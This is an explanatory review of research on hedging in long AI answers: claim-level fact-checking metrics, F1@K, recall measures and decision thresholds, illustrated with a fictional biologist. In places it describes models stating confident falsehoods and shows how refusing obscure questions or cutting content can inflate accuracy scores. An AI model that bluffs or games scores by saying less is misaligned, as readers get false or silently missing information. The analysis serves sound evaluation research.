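# Do Expressions of Uncertainty Reduce Factual Errors in Long AI Answers Without Making Them Less Complete?

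## Long answers, factual errors and ways to express doubt

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, produce text piece by piece from patterns learned from a very large body of writing. When people ask them for biographies, company profiles or accounts of diseases, they produce several paragraphs that mix true and false statements in the same confident tone. One remedy is to have the model mark the points it is unsure about. Advocates report that answers marked this way contain fewer errors and are no less complete. These two claims need to be checked separately, because the easiest way for a model to make fewer errors is to say less.

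Suppose a user asks about Hanna Brekke, an imaginary marine biologist, and the model returns this:

> Hanna Brekke is a Norwegian marine biologist. She was born on 12 March 1974 in Bergen and studied at the University of Oslo. She led an expedition to Svalbard, and in 2009 she published a field guide to Arctic molluscs.

Suppose also that Brekke was in fact born on 21 May 1974, studied in Tromsø and published the field guide in 2011, and that everything else in the answer is correct. A reader who does not already know these facts cannot tell which details are wrong, because the wrong ones are as plausible and as firmly worded as the right ones.

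Researchers call such falsehoods hallucinations, though usage varies. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe them as overconfident, plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose keeping the word for confident errors, meaning incorrect information given without a suitable qualification. They would treat an error with a proper hedge (wording that shows the model is unsure of a point) as a hypothesis for the reader to consider.

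This narrower sense suits a study of hedging, but it means that the number of hallucinations can fall without any errors being corrected. If "probably" were added to each of Brekke's three wrong details, they would no longer count as hallucinations, even though they would still be wrong.

Yona and colleagues want a model to express confidence when it would probably give the same answer if asked again, and uncertainty when it might well give a conflicting one. By that standard, DeepSeek-V3 should have expressed uncertainty about the birthday.

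### Claims and coverage

To say how much of an answer is wrong one needs a unit, and the sentence is too large. The second sentence about Brekke contains a correct birthplace, an incorrect birth date and an incorrect university. *FActScore* (2023), a method for scoring the factual precision of long texts, therefore works with the atomic fact, or atomic claim, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, defines as a short statement containing a single piece of information. The biography yields eight of them:

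- Brekke is Norwegian (true)
- she is a marine biologist (true)
- she was born on 12 March 1974 (false)
- she was born in Bergen (true)
- she studied at the University of Oslo (false)
- she led an expedition to Svalbard (true)
- she published a field guide to Arctic molluscs (true)
- she published it in 2009 (false)

Five of the claims are true and three are false. According to *OpenFActScore*, the method makes the simplifying assumptions that nobody could dispute whether the reference source supports a claim, and that every claim matters equally, so a wrong profession counts as much as a wrong year of publication. The division into claims is also somewhat arbitrary, since splitting the birth date into a year and a day would add one more true claim.

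An answer can also fail by leaving things out. "Hanna Brekke is a Norwegian marine biologist" contains no errors, but hardly anyone would accept it as a biography. Coverage, or comprehensiveness, is how much of the correct and relevant information an answer gives. Judging it requires some idea of what the answer should contain. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a set of test questions, includes that list in the question. Instead of just asking for an introduction to the film *The Godfather*, it asks for one that includes the director, producer, cast, release date and several other named points. An open request has no such list, so an answer can lose facts without anyone noticing.

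### Why one statement of confidence is not enough

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) contrasts two questions about George Orwell. A single confidence score is enough for "Who is the author of the novel 1984?", which has a one-sentence answer. "Who is George Orwell?" calls for a long answer that may mix correct and invented claims, and a single score cannot show which claims are correct.

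If a biography of thirty claims ends with the note "70% confident", the note might mean that about 21 of the claims are true. The reader then knows to expect about nine errors but not where they are. The note might instead mean that there is a 70% chance the whole biography is free of error, but by this measure even very good answers would get low confidence. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true and errors occur independently, an answer of thirty claims will contain 28.5 true ones on average, yet the chance that all thirty are true is about 21% (0.95^30). Nearly every long answer would deserve the same warning, and readers would soon learn to skip it. Similarly, Yona and colleagues point out that when a model hedges everything to the same degree, its hedges can match the overall error rate without showing how likely any particular statement is to be true.

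*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that people often use an answer before anyone can check every claim in it. Confidence scores could help them decide what to check when they can't check everything. A score for the whole answer helps someone choose which of many answers to check, but someone reading a single biography needs to know which lines in it to check.

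A single answer may also contain different kinds of error. *DECK* (2026), which sorts hallucinations by how consistently and how confidently a model produces them, describes a biography that repeats a common misconception and also makes fabricated claims about obscure dates. This example sketches how the scheme would extend to long answers; the paper's experiments cover short ones. If the model is asked again, the dates will probably change, as Kalai's birthday did, while the misconception will tend to stay the same. Hedging can address the fabricated dates, but the misconception is what Yona and colleagues call an honest mistake, which only better knowledge will remove.

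### What a model can do with a doubtful claim

If the model is unsure of Brekke's date of birth, it can treat the date in six ways. Because it does not know whether the date is right, each way has to be judged both if the date is right and if it is wrong.

| Treatment | Wording | If 12 March 1974 is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assert | "She was born on 12 March 1974." | The reader has the date. | The reader has a false date and no warning. |
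| Qualify | "She was probably born on 12 March 1974." | The reader has the date but relies on it less. | The reader has a false date with a warning. |
| Admit a gap | "I am not sure when she was born." | The reader loses the date and knows it is missing. | The reader avoids the error and knows the date is missing. |
| Make vaguer | "She was born in 1974." | The reader keeps the year and loses the day. | The reader still has a true statement, provided the year is right. |
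| Omit | No mention of her birth date | The reader loses the date and may not notice. | The reader avoids the error and may not notice the gap. |
| Decline | "I cannot give a reliable account of Hanna Brekke." | The reader loses the date and every other true claim. | The reader avoids every error and loses every true claim. |

An answer can express uncertainty through a qualified claim, such as "She was probably born on 12 March 1974", or an admitted gap, such as "I am not sure when she was born". Both are honest about the doubt, but only the qualified claim includes a date.

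*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) offers a way to tell them apart. Its method adds hedges to training answers and requires that the rest of the content stay the same. We can apply this to the Brekke example by deleting the hedging words. Deleting "probably" from the qualified claim restores the original claim, but deleting "I am not sure when" from the admitted gap leaves only the information that she was born. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give an example of an admitted gap in *LoGU*, an experiment in training models to hedge. They change a statement that a person was born on August 15, 1974 into "I am not sure when" that person was born.

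Some wordings fall between the two. The instructions in *LoGU* also produce sentences such as "It is unclear whether Chief Jones is a respected figure." One could likewise write that it is unclear whether Brekke was born on 12 March 1974. Readers can still look up the date, but the sentence no longer suggests that it is right. A count of the content kept will therefore depend on whether it includes such details.

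A reader can do more with a qualified claim than with an admitted gap. The claim gives a date to check, and a rough date is enough for some purposes, such as working out whether Brekke was an adult by 1995. Unlike an admitted gap, it can also express a degree of doubt, either in words from "possibly" to "very likely" or as a figure such as "I am 70% sure". But if the date is wrong, a reader who forgets the word "probably" is left with the error the hedge was meant to prevent. An admitted gap avoids this risk because it gives no date.

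Whether a hedged guess is better than no answer depends on how likely the guess is to be right. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its public guidelines for model behavior, ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say the document was revised in August 2026. Under the 2025 ranking, a hedged guess is better than no answer if it is right and worse if it is wrong. If a right hedged guess helps the reader as much as a wrong one harms them, the model should offer its guess whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. OpenAI's recommended wording roughly follows this rule, with "I think" or "It might be" when the model has a leading guess and "I don't know" when it has none.

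One of the document's examples is about an MD5 hash, a string of 32 characters that a program computes from a piece of text. If the model has not memorised the hash, OpenAI approves an answer that expresses doubt and recommends a tool, and rejects "I believe it's" followed by a wrong string. Qualified claims are better suited to biographies, partly because a nearly correct birth date is often still useful, while a nearly correct hash is not.

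Making a claim vaguer works when only part of it is in doubt. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses the example of Amelia Earhart's birth on July 24, 1897, where a model may be unsure of the day but confident of the month and year. The model can then give a less exact date. For Brekke, it could replace 12 March 1974 with March 1974, then 1974, then the 1970s, and finally omit the date. "March 1974" would still be false, but "1974" would be true. Kalai and colleagues similarly contrast "September 30", a bluff if the model does not know the date, with "Sometime in autumn". Readers can use the vaguer statement without discounting it, because it is a plain assertion, but they can't tell from it that a more exact answer was in doubt. A model can also combine vagueness with an expression of doubt, as in "she was probably born in 1974".

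An AI can also leave out an uncertain detail, as OpenAI advises when the detail is not essential to the response. It can be hard to decide which details are essential. Few readers would miss the year of the field guide, but many would expect a biography to give a date of birth. Declining the whole question, which researchers call abstention, is reasonable when the question has one short answer, because no other information is lost. Goren and colleagues call it excessively restrictive for a biography that may run to dozens of sentences. In the Brekke example, abstaining would avoid three false claims but also lose five true ones.

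### How a model learns to hedge

The simplest method is to tell the model in the prompt to express uncertainty about anything it is unsure of, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The alternative is further training, for which three methods recur in this research. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model example questions with answers, which here already contain suitable hedges, and adjust it to make those exact answers more likely. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better. Its most common form in this field, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the model to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a rule scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. *LoVeC* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to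 the confidence that models state in long answers.

### The claim to be tested

*LoGU* makes the best-known version of the claim, reporting higher factual accuracy and fewer incorrect statements while preserving the overall comprehensiveness of the answers. Yona and colleagues give a general argument for why something like this should be possible. They argue that a model that answers everything will make confident errors, while one that withholds whatever it doubts will suppress true information along with false, a loss they call the "utility tax". Hedging appears to avoid both problems because doubtful but true statements stay in the answer as estimates.

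Yona and colleagues limit their argument to short factual questions, and applying it to long answers is not straightforward. The argument depends on qualified claims, which still give the reader an estimate. The rewriting in *LoGU* mostly uses admissions of not knowing, which leave the estimate out. Such an admission makes the answer less complete when it replaces a true claim, but not when it replaces a false one.

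In Brekke's biography, a version that drops only errors can look much like one that also drops a true claim. Suppose training leads the model to admit gaps about her birth date, her university and the year of the field guide. The three errors are gone and the five true claims remain, so the biography is more accurate and no less complete. If the model also writes that it is not sure where she was born, the biography is still free of errors and about as long, but the reader no longer learns that she came from Bergen.

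## Measuring accuracy, errors and coverage together

Accuracy tests score only the claims that remain in an answer, so they don't detect the loss of Brekke's birthplace. A fair test of hedging must therefore also measure coverage. Researchers have good methods for measuring accuracy and rougher ones for coverage.

### From an answer to a list of verdicts

Nearly every measure begins with a program that splits the answer into claims, looks for evidence on each one, and decides whether the evidence supports it.

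*FActScore* set the pattern in 2023 by scoring long answers claim by claim. The researchers asked three commercial systems, InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI, for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT split the answers into claims, and human annotators corrected the splits. Fact-checkers then compared each claim with Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. An answer's score is the share of all its claims that are supported, and a system's score is the average over the answers it gives. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%.

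A true claim can count against an answer under this scheme. In one biography, one of the systems wrote that the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in a certain television series. Wikipedia did not support this, so the annotators labelled as irrelevant the accompanying claim that the series is a TV show, but that claim still counted in the denominator.

Checking by hand cost about four dollars per biography, so *FActScore* also includes an automatic check. For each claim, it retrieves passages from the person's Wikipedia page, gives them to a language model, and asks whether the claim is true or false.

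Wei and colleagues took the method beyond biographies in 2024 with SAFE, which they used on LongFact, a set of questions that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes SAFE's steps. SAFE extracts claims with almost the same instructions as *FActScore*. It then replaces phrases like "the expedition" with names, which matters because it looks for evidence with Google rather than on one known page. Next it drops claims that seem irrelevant to the question, and finally it searches for evidence and gives a verdict on each remaining claim.

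Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracts too many claims. It split one sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. It reads each sentence together with its neighbours so that it can resolve pronouns as it extracts claims, and it skips advice, fiction and opinion. For each claim, it collects up to ten Google results, and a language model decides whether they support the claim. Three annotators compared lists of claims from the two methods and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgments.

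VeriScore is slow. Extracting the claims from 400 answers took about four hours on one graphics processor. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster measure built on VeriScore.

### Accuracy and error counts

Yang and colleagues, in *LoGU*, use the verdicts to sort claims into three groups: correct claims, incorrect claims, and claims with an expression of uncertainty. If *S* is the number of correct claims and *W* the number of incorrect ones, both without a hedge, then factual accuracy is

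FA = S / (S + W)

and the error count is the average of *W* over all answers. Hedged claims appear in neither *S* nor *W*.

The error count and FA can both improve while an answer gets worse. An answer with 12 right and 8 wrong claims has an FA of 60%. Cutting it in half may leave 6 right and 4 wrong, which halves the error count but leaves FA at 60%. Cutting it to three correct claims would raise FA to 100%.

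*FActScore* acknowledges that its metric also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. It gives the example of a biography of Mary I of England that reports her exclusion from the line of succession but never explains how she got back into it. Every statement in such a biography could be true even though it omits the turning point of her life. In the paper's comparison of 7-billion-parameter models, Alpaca and Vicuna both scored about 40%, but Alpaca made about 17 claims per biography and Vicuna about 46. That is roughly 7 supported claims per biography for Alpaca and 18 for Vicuna.

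Declining to answer can also raise the score, because the average covers only the questions the system answers. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. A model with those scores on two groups of equal size would average 48%, but it could reach 80% by refusing to discuss the obscure people. The paper therefore recommends reporting the share of refusals and the average number of claims alongside the score.

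### F1@K

Wei and colleagues introduced a measure that puts precision and an estimate of recall into one number. It requires a target, *K*, which is the number of correct claims that earns full marks for recall. With *N* as the number of claims that the checker counts,

P = S / N

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

and the score is 0 if no claim is correct. The last line is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of its two parts, so high precision cannot make up for very low recall.

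Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found this effect in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model under several rewards, including one whose only factual component was how truthful the claims looked. On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, this reward raised precision from 0.435 to 0.724, the highest of any version they trained, but lowered recall from 0.661 to 0.369 and F1@32 from 0.511 to 0.422. On LongFact, however, the same reward raised precision and left recall about the same.

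As long as *S* is no larger than *K*, the formula simplifies to 2S / (N + K). Removing a wrong claim then always raises the score, because it shrinks only the denominator. Removing a claim that may be right raises the expected score exactly when the claim's chance of being right is below half the current score. At a score of 0.75 that threshold is 37.5%, so to raise its expected F1@K, a model should withhold a claim with a one-in-three chance of being right and assert one with a 50% chance.

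Once an answer has *K* correct claims, its recall is 1 and further correct claims can't raise it. With K = 12, an error-free answer scores 1.0 whether it has 12 claims or 30, so training could remove 18 true claims from every such 30-claim answer without changing the score.

F1@K therefore depends heavily on how researchers choose *K*. For each kind of question, Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims extracted per answer across all 16 models they compare. This gives 26 for biographies, 32 for LongFact and 11 for ordinary chatbot requests. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) also uses VeriScore but sets *K* to the median number of *supported* claims, which makes the target easier to reach. Li and colleagues fix *K* in advance, at 32 for LongWiki and 64 for LongFact. These differences make F1@K scores from different papers hard to compare, even on the same questions.

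When *K* is the median number of claims, a model's score also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose three models answer a question with 12, 20 and 40 claims, so that *K* = 20, and 18 of the second model's 20 claims are right. It scores 0.90. If the researchers replace the shortest answer with one of 45 claims, *K* rises to 40 and the second model's score falls to 0.60, although its answer has not changed. In a study of hedging, *K* can instead fall if several of the models hedge heavily and the checker does not extract hedged claims. The scores then understate the loss of coverage.

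Song and colleagues note that the measure favours longer outputs, and that it is debatable whether longer is better. One version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 9 sentences per answer and averaged 43.5 out of 100, while another wrote about 16 and averaged 56.0. They attribute the gap to recall.

### What a hedge does to the score

None of these formulas specifies how to score a hedged claim such as "She was probably born in Bergen". A checker can leave the claim out of the count, remove "probably" and check the rest, or judge the sentence with "probably" included. This choice can affect the scores more than the training method being tested does.

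Suppose an answer contains 12 right claims and 8 wrong ones, and K = 12. FA is 60%, recall is 1 and F1@K is 0.75. Now suppose the model hedges six of the wrong claims and, by mistake, two of the right ones.

| Version of the answer and scoring rule | Right | Wrong | FA | F1@K (K = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 12 | 8 | 60% | 0.75 |
| Eight hedges, left out of the count | 10 | 2 | 83% | 0.83 |
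| Eight hedges, stripped before checking | 12 | 8 | 60% | 0.75 |
| Eight hedges, judged as written, none accepted | 10 | 10 | 50% | 0.63 |
| Eight hedges, judged as written, all accepted | 18 | 2 | 90% | 0.95 |
| The same eight claims deleted | 10 | 2 | 83% | 0.83 |

Yang and colleagues do not count hedged claims. Under that rule, the answer's accuracy rises by 23 points and its errors fall from eight to two, but it also loses two correct claims. The effect on F1@K depends on *K*. With K = 20, the gain in precision outweighs the lost claims, but the score rises only from 0.60 to 0.625. The two versions tie at K = 28, and the original answer scores higher when K is above 28.

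Deleting the eight claims has the same effect on every figure in the table as hedging them. A study that excludes hedged claims from scoring and reports FA, error count and F1@K therefore cannot show that hedging is better than saying less. The equal scores are roughly fair if the hedges are admitted gaps, because the reader does lose the content. But if they are qualified claims, excluding them understates what the reader receives, since all 12 true statements are still in the answer, two of them with a warning.

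Stripping the hedges has the opposite fault. It treats "She was probably born on 12 March 1974" as if the model had stated the date outright, so the model gets no credit for hedging appropriately. It also handles admitted gaps badly. If a model says it doesn't know when she was born, stripping that admission leaves "she was born", which would count as a correct claim.

If the checker judges each sentence as written, the result depends on how it reads a hedge. An admission of ignorance is a statement about the model, and no page on Brekke can confirm it. *FActScore* has a similar real case, in which PerplexityAI wrote that the life of Zamfir Arbore is not well documented and that little information about him is available, and the claim was counted as unsupported. If the checker treats all eight hedges this way, the more candid answer drops to 50%. A lenient checker might reason that a date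 "may" be right whatever the records say and accept all eight, which gives 90%. Human judges can also disagree over small words. Song and colleagues trace one disagreement between their annotators to "can" in a claim and "could" in the evidence.

The same text can therefore score anywhere from 50% to 90%. For a hedged answer, sorting the correct claims into three groups would be more informative: those still asserted, those kept with a qualification, and those replaced by an admission of not knowing. In the example, the first group shrinks from 12 claims to 10, and the other two claims fall into the second or third group depending on how the two misplaced hedges are worded.

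### Uncertain accuracy

FA does not reveal whether the model hedged the right things. For that, Yang and colleagues define uncertain accuracy:

UA = hedges on points the model does not know / all hedges

To check whether each hedge was justified, the researchers turn the hedged point into a short question for the model. For example, a hedge about a company's founding date becomes "When was the company founded?", and the hedge counts as justified if the model answers wrongly. They use GPT-4o to identify and exclude vague hedges, such as "I am not sure about her early life".

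If the short questions give the same results as the long answer, UA in the worked example is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Multiplying (1 − UA) by the number of hedges estimates how many facts the model hedged even though it knew them. At a UA of 75%, that is two facts in an answer with 8 hedges and ten in an answer with 40, so UA is a poor guide to coverage without the number of hedges.

UA also ignores errors that carry no hedge. A model that hedges one of its eight wrong claims and states the other seven flatly has a UA of 100%. The short question is also an imperfect probe. A model may name the right university when asked directly but the wrong one in the middle of a biography. The hedge in the biography was then useful, but it counts as a mistake. Yang and colleagues list both the probing method and the choice of points among their limitations. *UNCLE* later addressed the choice of points by naming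 them in the question.

### Why length is a poor substitute

Yang and colleagues do not report recall, because their three sets of questions come without reference answers. They support their claim that content is preserved with the length of the answers and the total number of claims. Length is an unreliable measure of content when answers hedge, because admitting to not knowing a fact ("I am not sure when she was born") takes at least as many words as stating it ("She was born in 1974"). On LongFact, one of their models wrote about 283 tokens (pieces of text, mostly words or parts of words) per answer before training and 278 after it, while the number of correct claims fell from 28.4 to 21.8.

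Total claim counts have a similar problem if they include hedges. The worked example has 20 claims both before and after hedging, although the reader gets two fewer firm, true statements. Leaving out the hedges lowers the count from 20 to 12, which overstates the loss because six of the eight missing claims were false. Any claim count also rises when the text is split into smaller claims, as with the four claims about Longwood House.

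Counting the correct claims that are still asserted avoids most of this, and anyone can calculate that count from FA and the number of asserted claims. But the count still gives every fact the same weight and does not show which facts are no longer asserted.

### Recall against a list of facts

Several recent methods find the missing facts by drawing up a list of expected ones from outside sources and checking the answer against it.

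Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object to *K* because the number of facts a good answer needs depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants, neither of which can be inferred from how other models usually answer. They retrieve documents on the question, have a language model extract separate facts from them, and merge duplicates. Recall is the share of these facts that the answer covers. A language model also rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. Each rating *r* is rescaled to (r − 1)/4, which ranges from 0 to 1, and the fact's importance is a weighted sum of its two rescaled ratings. Weighted recall is the total importance of the covered facts divided by the total importance of all facts.

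Suppose the list for Brekke has three entries, and that relevance and salience count equally. Her profession is rated 5 on both, which gives it an importance of 2. The expedition to Svalbard is rated 4 and 3, for an importance of 1.25, and the year of the field guide is rated 2 and 2, for an importance of 0.5. An answer that omits only the year and one that omits only her profession both have an unweighted recall of 67%, and F1@K would give them the same score. Weighted recall is 87% without the year but only 47% without her profession.

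Jafari and colleagues tested six models on 183 biographies, 200 LongFact questions and 200 questions from LongForm, a collection of writing tasks. They conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. Their figures support this for biographies and for LongForm, where GPT-4o-mini, for example, had 33.4% precision and 7.2% recall. On LongFact, however, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The importance ratings gave a more consistent result, with models covering the few most important facts more reliably than the full list. This is mildly encouraging for hedging, since the facts a model is least sure of may often be the ones a reader would miss least, but the study did not test hedged answers.

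The claim-to-fact ratio, the number of claims in an answer divided by the number of facts on the reference list, reveals padding. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims for every reference fact and covered 44.4% of the facts, while GPT-4o-mini made 5.2 and covered 42.6%. The reference lists averaged 7.4 facts, so Gemini wrote about 21 more claims per answer, but its recall was less than two points higher and its precision was 10 points lower. F1@K would have counted any true extra claims toward recall, relevant or not, until the answer reached *K* true claims.

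The absolute figures should be treated with caution. No model's biographies had a precision above 14.1%, whereas ChatGPT had reached 58.3% in *FActScore* three years earlier, and the newer models are unlikely to be that much worse. A biography's reference list held only 11.4 facts on average, so the retrieved documents probably contained little information, and in every test the largest group of claims was those that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted. A short list also makes recall unstable, because each fact changes it by almost nine percentage points.

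A second method is meant to tell the user what is missing. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, start from a set of background texts and sort their relevant facts into those the answer covers and those it lacks. They compare three ways of doing so:

- splitting the texts and the answer into statements and testing whether a statement in the answer implies each one in the texts
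- drawing up questions, answering them once from the texts and once from the answer, and comparing the results
- giving a language model the question, the texts and the answer together and asking it for the two lists

Any of the three could show that the answer no longer includes Brekke's birthplace, whereas F1@K would show at most that recall has fallen. They can also expose a one-sided answer. If two sources conflict and the answer gives only one version, each of its claims may have support, and F1@K cannot detect that the other version is missing.

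Comparing facts is difficult because the same fact can appear in different words and the same words can refer to different things. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) illustrates this with a question about influential European film directors. One answer credits "Il Maestro" with *Eight and a Half*, which covers Federico Fellini without naming him. It also names Jean-Luc Godard, but only as an influence on someone else, and a "Bergman Jr." who is not Ingmar Bergman. For each reference fact, LongRecall first finds statements in the answer with similar wording and uses a language model to check whether any of them implies the fact. If none does, it repeats the check on statements with similar meaning. F1@K would count a true remark about Godard's influence towards recall, while LongRecall would still list Godard as missing.

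Scoring hedged claims remains a problem even with reference lists. Jafari and colleagues instruct their judge to count a fact as covered only if a careful reader with nothing but the answer "would be confident that the fact is true". "She was probably born in Bergen" may well fail that test and score the same as an answer that omits her birthplace. The question-based method of Dejl and colleagues discards content that a text expresses with too little confidence, so it can also count a true but hedged claim as missing.

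### How often the automatic steps go wrong

Splitting an answer into claims is the least settled step. When human annotators reviewed the claims InstructGPT had split out for *FActScore*, they split them further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. SAFE's relevance check also introduced errors. When Song and colleagues ran it on 211 claims, it removed 11% of them, and more than half of those removed were relevant.

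An automatic checker can estimate average accuracy well and still misjudge single claims, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out. The best automatic versions of *FActScore* came within two percentage points of the human scores. On ChatGPT's biographies, one of its checkers came within 0.4 points of the human average, but its F1 for identifying unsupported claims was only 70.5 out of 100. Another checker had an F1 of 80.2, but it leaned towards accepting claims and overestimated the average by 6.8 points. The first checker is good enough for comparing overall accuracy, but the second is the one to use for deciding which claims a model should have hedged.

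A checker's mistakes that cancel out before hedging may not cancel out after it. Random mistakes, for example, make hedging look less useful than it is. If a checker gets 10% of true claims and 10% of false claims wrong, and hedging raises an answer's real FA from 60% to 83%, the measured FA will rise from 58% to 77%, a gain of 19 points instead of 23.

Missing evidence can also make hedging look better at preventing errors than it is. For VeriScore, annotators judged 320 claims against the search results for each. They found support for 55% and a contradiction for fewer than 3%; for the rest, the evidence was inconclusive. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so most of its "errors" are claims that nobody has shown to be false. Song and colleagues checked 15 of the inconclusive claims further. The full web pages confirmed one, and more searching found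 weak evidence against another. In *FActScore*, 3 of 30 unsupported claims about little-known people had support elsewhere on the web. A model that learns to hedge obscure details will hedge some true claims like these, and the checker will count each one as an error avoided.

These rates come from models of 2023 and 2024. Newer studies use stronger checkers, such as GPT-5 in *Only Say What You Know*, which should misread fewer passages but will not necessarily find more evidence. *FActScore* examined 30 mistakes by its best single-claim checker and found that 70% arose because the retrieved passages contained nothing that directly settled the claim.

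Checking for missing facts is even less reliable. Dejl and colleagues inspected the output of their three methods on 50 samples. It was fully correct in 48% of cases for the statement-based method, 66% for the question-based method and 88% for the single prompt. The single prompt is the simplest method and did best, but the quality of its output varied more with the choice of language model. The question-based and single-prompt methods also produced different completeness scores for the same answers. For the model that scored highest under both, the average was 71% with one method and 83% with the other.

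LongRecall achieved an F1 of up to 0.91 for matching facts in answers that amount to lists of names, compared with 0.52 for a single prompt to a language model. On paragraphs written by experts, its best F1 in the same test was 0.55, and the version with that score found only 44% of the true matches. Most hedged answers are paragraphs of this kind. A small drop in measured recall after training could therefore come from matching errors, and a real loss of a few facts could go unnoticed.

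## What theory predicts about the trade-off

Whether a model should assert a doubtful claim depends on how likely the claim is to be true and on how the harm of a false statement compares with the benefit of a true one. Suppose a true assertion is worth *u1* to the reader, a false one costs *u2*, and leaving the claim out is worth 0. A claim with probability *p* of being true is then worth p·u1 − (1 − p)·u2 on average, and the model should assert it when

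p ≥ u2 / (u1 + u2)

If a false statement does three times as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold is 0.75. *Only Say What You Know* states the same rule in an appendix and shows that a model following the rule loses at most (u1 + u2)ε per claim if its estimate of *p* is off by at most ε.

### Adding hedges to the rule

A qualified claim, such as "She was probably born on 12 March 1974", gives the model a third option. Suppose it is worth *h1* if the date is right and costs *h2* if the date is wrong. Qualifying is better than omitting when

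p ≥ h2 / (h1 + h2)

and asserting is better than qualifying when

p ≥ (u2 − h2) / ((u1 − h1) + (u2 − h2))

The values in this table are invented for illustration.

| Treatment | If true | If false | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assert | 1 | −3 | 4p − 3 |
| Qualify | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6p − 0.2 |
| Omit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without hedges, the model asserts claims that have at least a 75% chance of being correct and omits the rest. With hedges, it asserts claims above about 82%, qualifies those between 33% and 82%, and omits those below 33%. If Brekke's birth date has a 60% chance of being correct, asserting it is worth −0.6 on average and qualifying it is worth 0.16.

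The model now hedges claims between 0.33 and 0.75, which it used to leave out. But it also hedges claims between 0.75 and 0.82, which it used to assert. The threshold for asserting rises whenever a hedge is worth using at all, because asserting a claim at the old threshold is worth exactly 0 and hedging it is then worth more. Theory therefore predicts that good hedging gives the reader more information but fewer firm statements. The drop in firm statements is larger if the model previously asserted everything, because it now hedges or omits every claim below 0.82.

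The range for qualifying also depends on whether readers notice the hedge. If a quarter of them ignore "probably" and read the claim as a plain assertion, a qualified claim is worth 0.55 when true and −0.9 when false, and the lower threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.62. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that it may be better to withhold doubtful answers from users who disregard low-confidence warnings.

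Admitting a gap, by contrast, has the same value whether or not the model's best guess was right, because a statement like "I am not sure when she was born" contains no date. If that value is 0, admitting a gap is equivalent to omitting the claim, and the threshold for asserting goes back to 0.75. If it is 0.05, because the reader at least learns that something is missing, the threshold is 0.76. In both cases, the reader gets none of the claims whose probability of being true is between 0.33 and 0.75. Of ten claims that each have a 60% chance of being true, six are true on average, and a model that admits a gap for each one leaves out all six.

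A model that can use both kinds of hedge should say it doesn't know when its confidence in a claim is below about 0.42, qualify the claim when its confidence is between there and 0.82, and state it without a hedge above that. This is close to the wording OpenAI recommends.

### Why fewer errors mean fewer true statements

A model that could perfectly separate its true claims from its false ones would face no trade-off. Real models separate them imperfectly, so some true claims look doubtful and some false ones look certain. Suppose a model produces 100 claims, 70 of them true, and flags the uncertain ones. The last two columns use the values above to compare omitting the flagged claims with qualifying them.

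| Claims flagged | True claims still asserted | False claims still asserted | Factual accuracy | Value if omitted | Value if qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 70% | −20 | −20 |
| 80% of false, 20% of true | 56 | 6 | 90% | 38 | 38.8 |
| 95% of false, 50% of true | 35 | 1.5 | 96% | 30.5 | 38.8 |
| All false, no true | 70 | 0 | 100% | 70 | 64 |

Flagging 80% of the false claims removes 24 errors but also 14 true assertions. Raising that share to 95% removes only 4.5 more errors and another 21 true assertions, nearly five for each additional error. The accuracy of the remaining assertions still rises, from 90% to 96%.

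If the model omits the claims it flags, the stricter setting is worse, at 30.5 against 38. If it qualifies them instead, the two settings are equal. Qualifying claims makes flagging too many of them much less harmful, but the stricter setting still gives the reader 35 firm true statements instead of 56.

### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers often judge a model's confidence by its calibration. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if 70% of the claims given 70% confidence are true, 90% of those given 90% are true, and so on. Discrimination is the ability to give true claims higher confidence than false ones, and a model can be perfectly calibrated without it.

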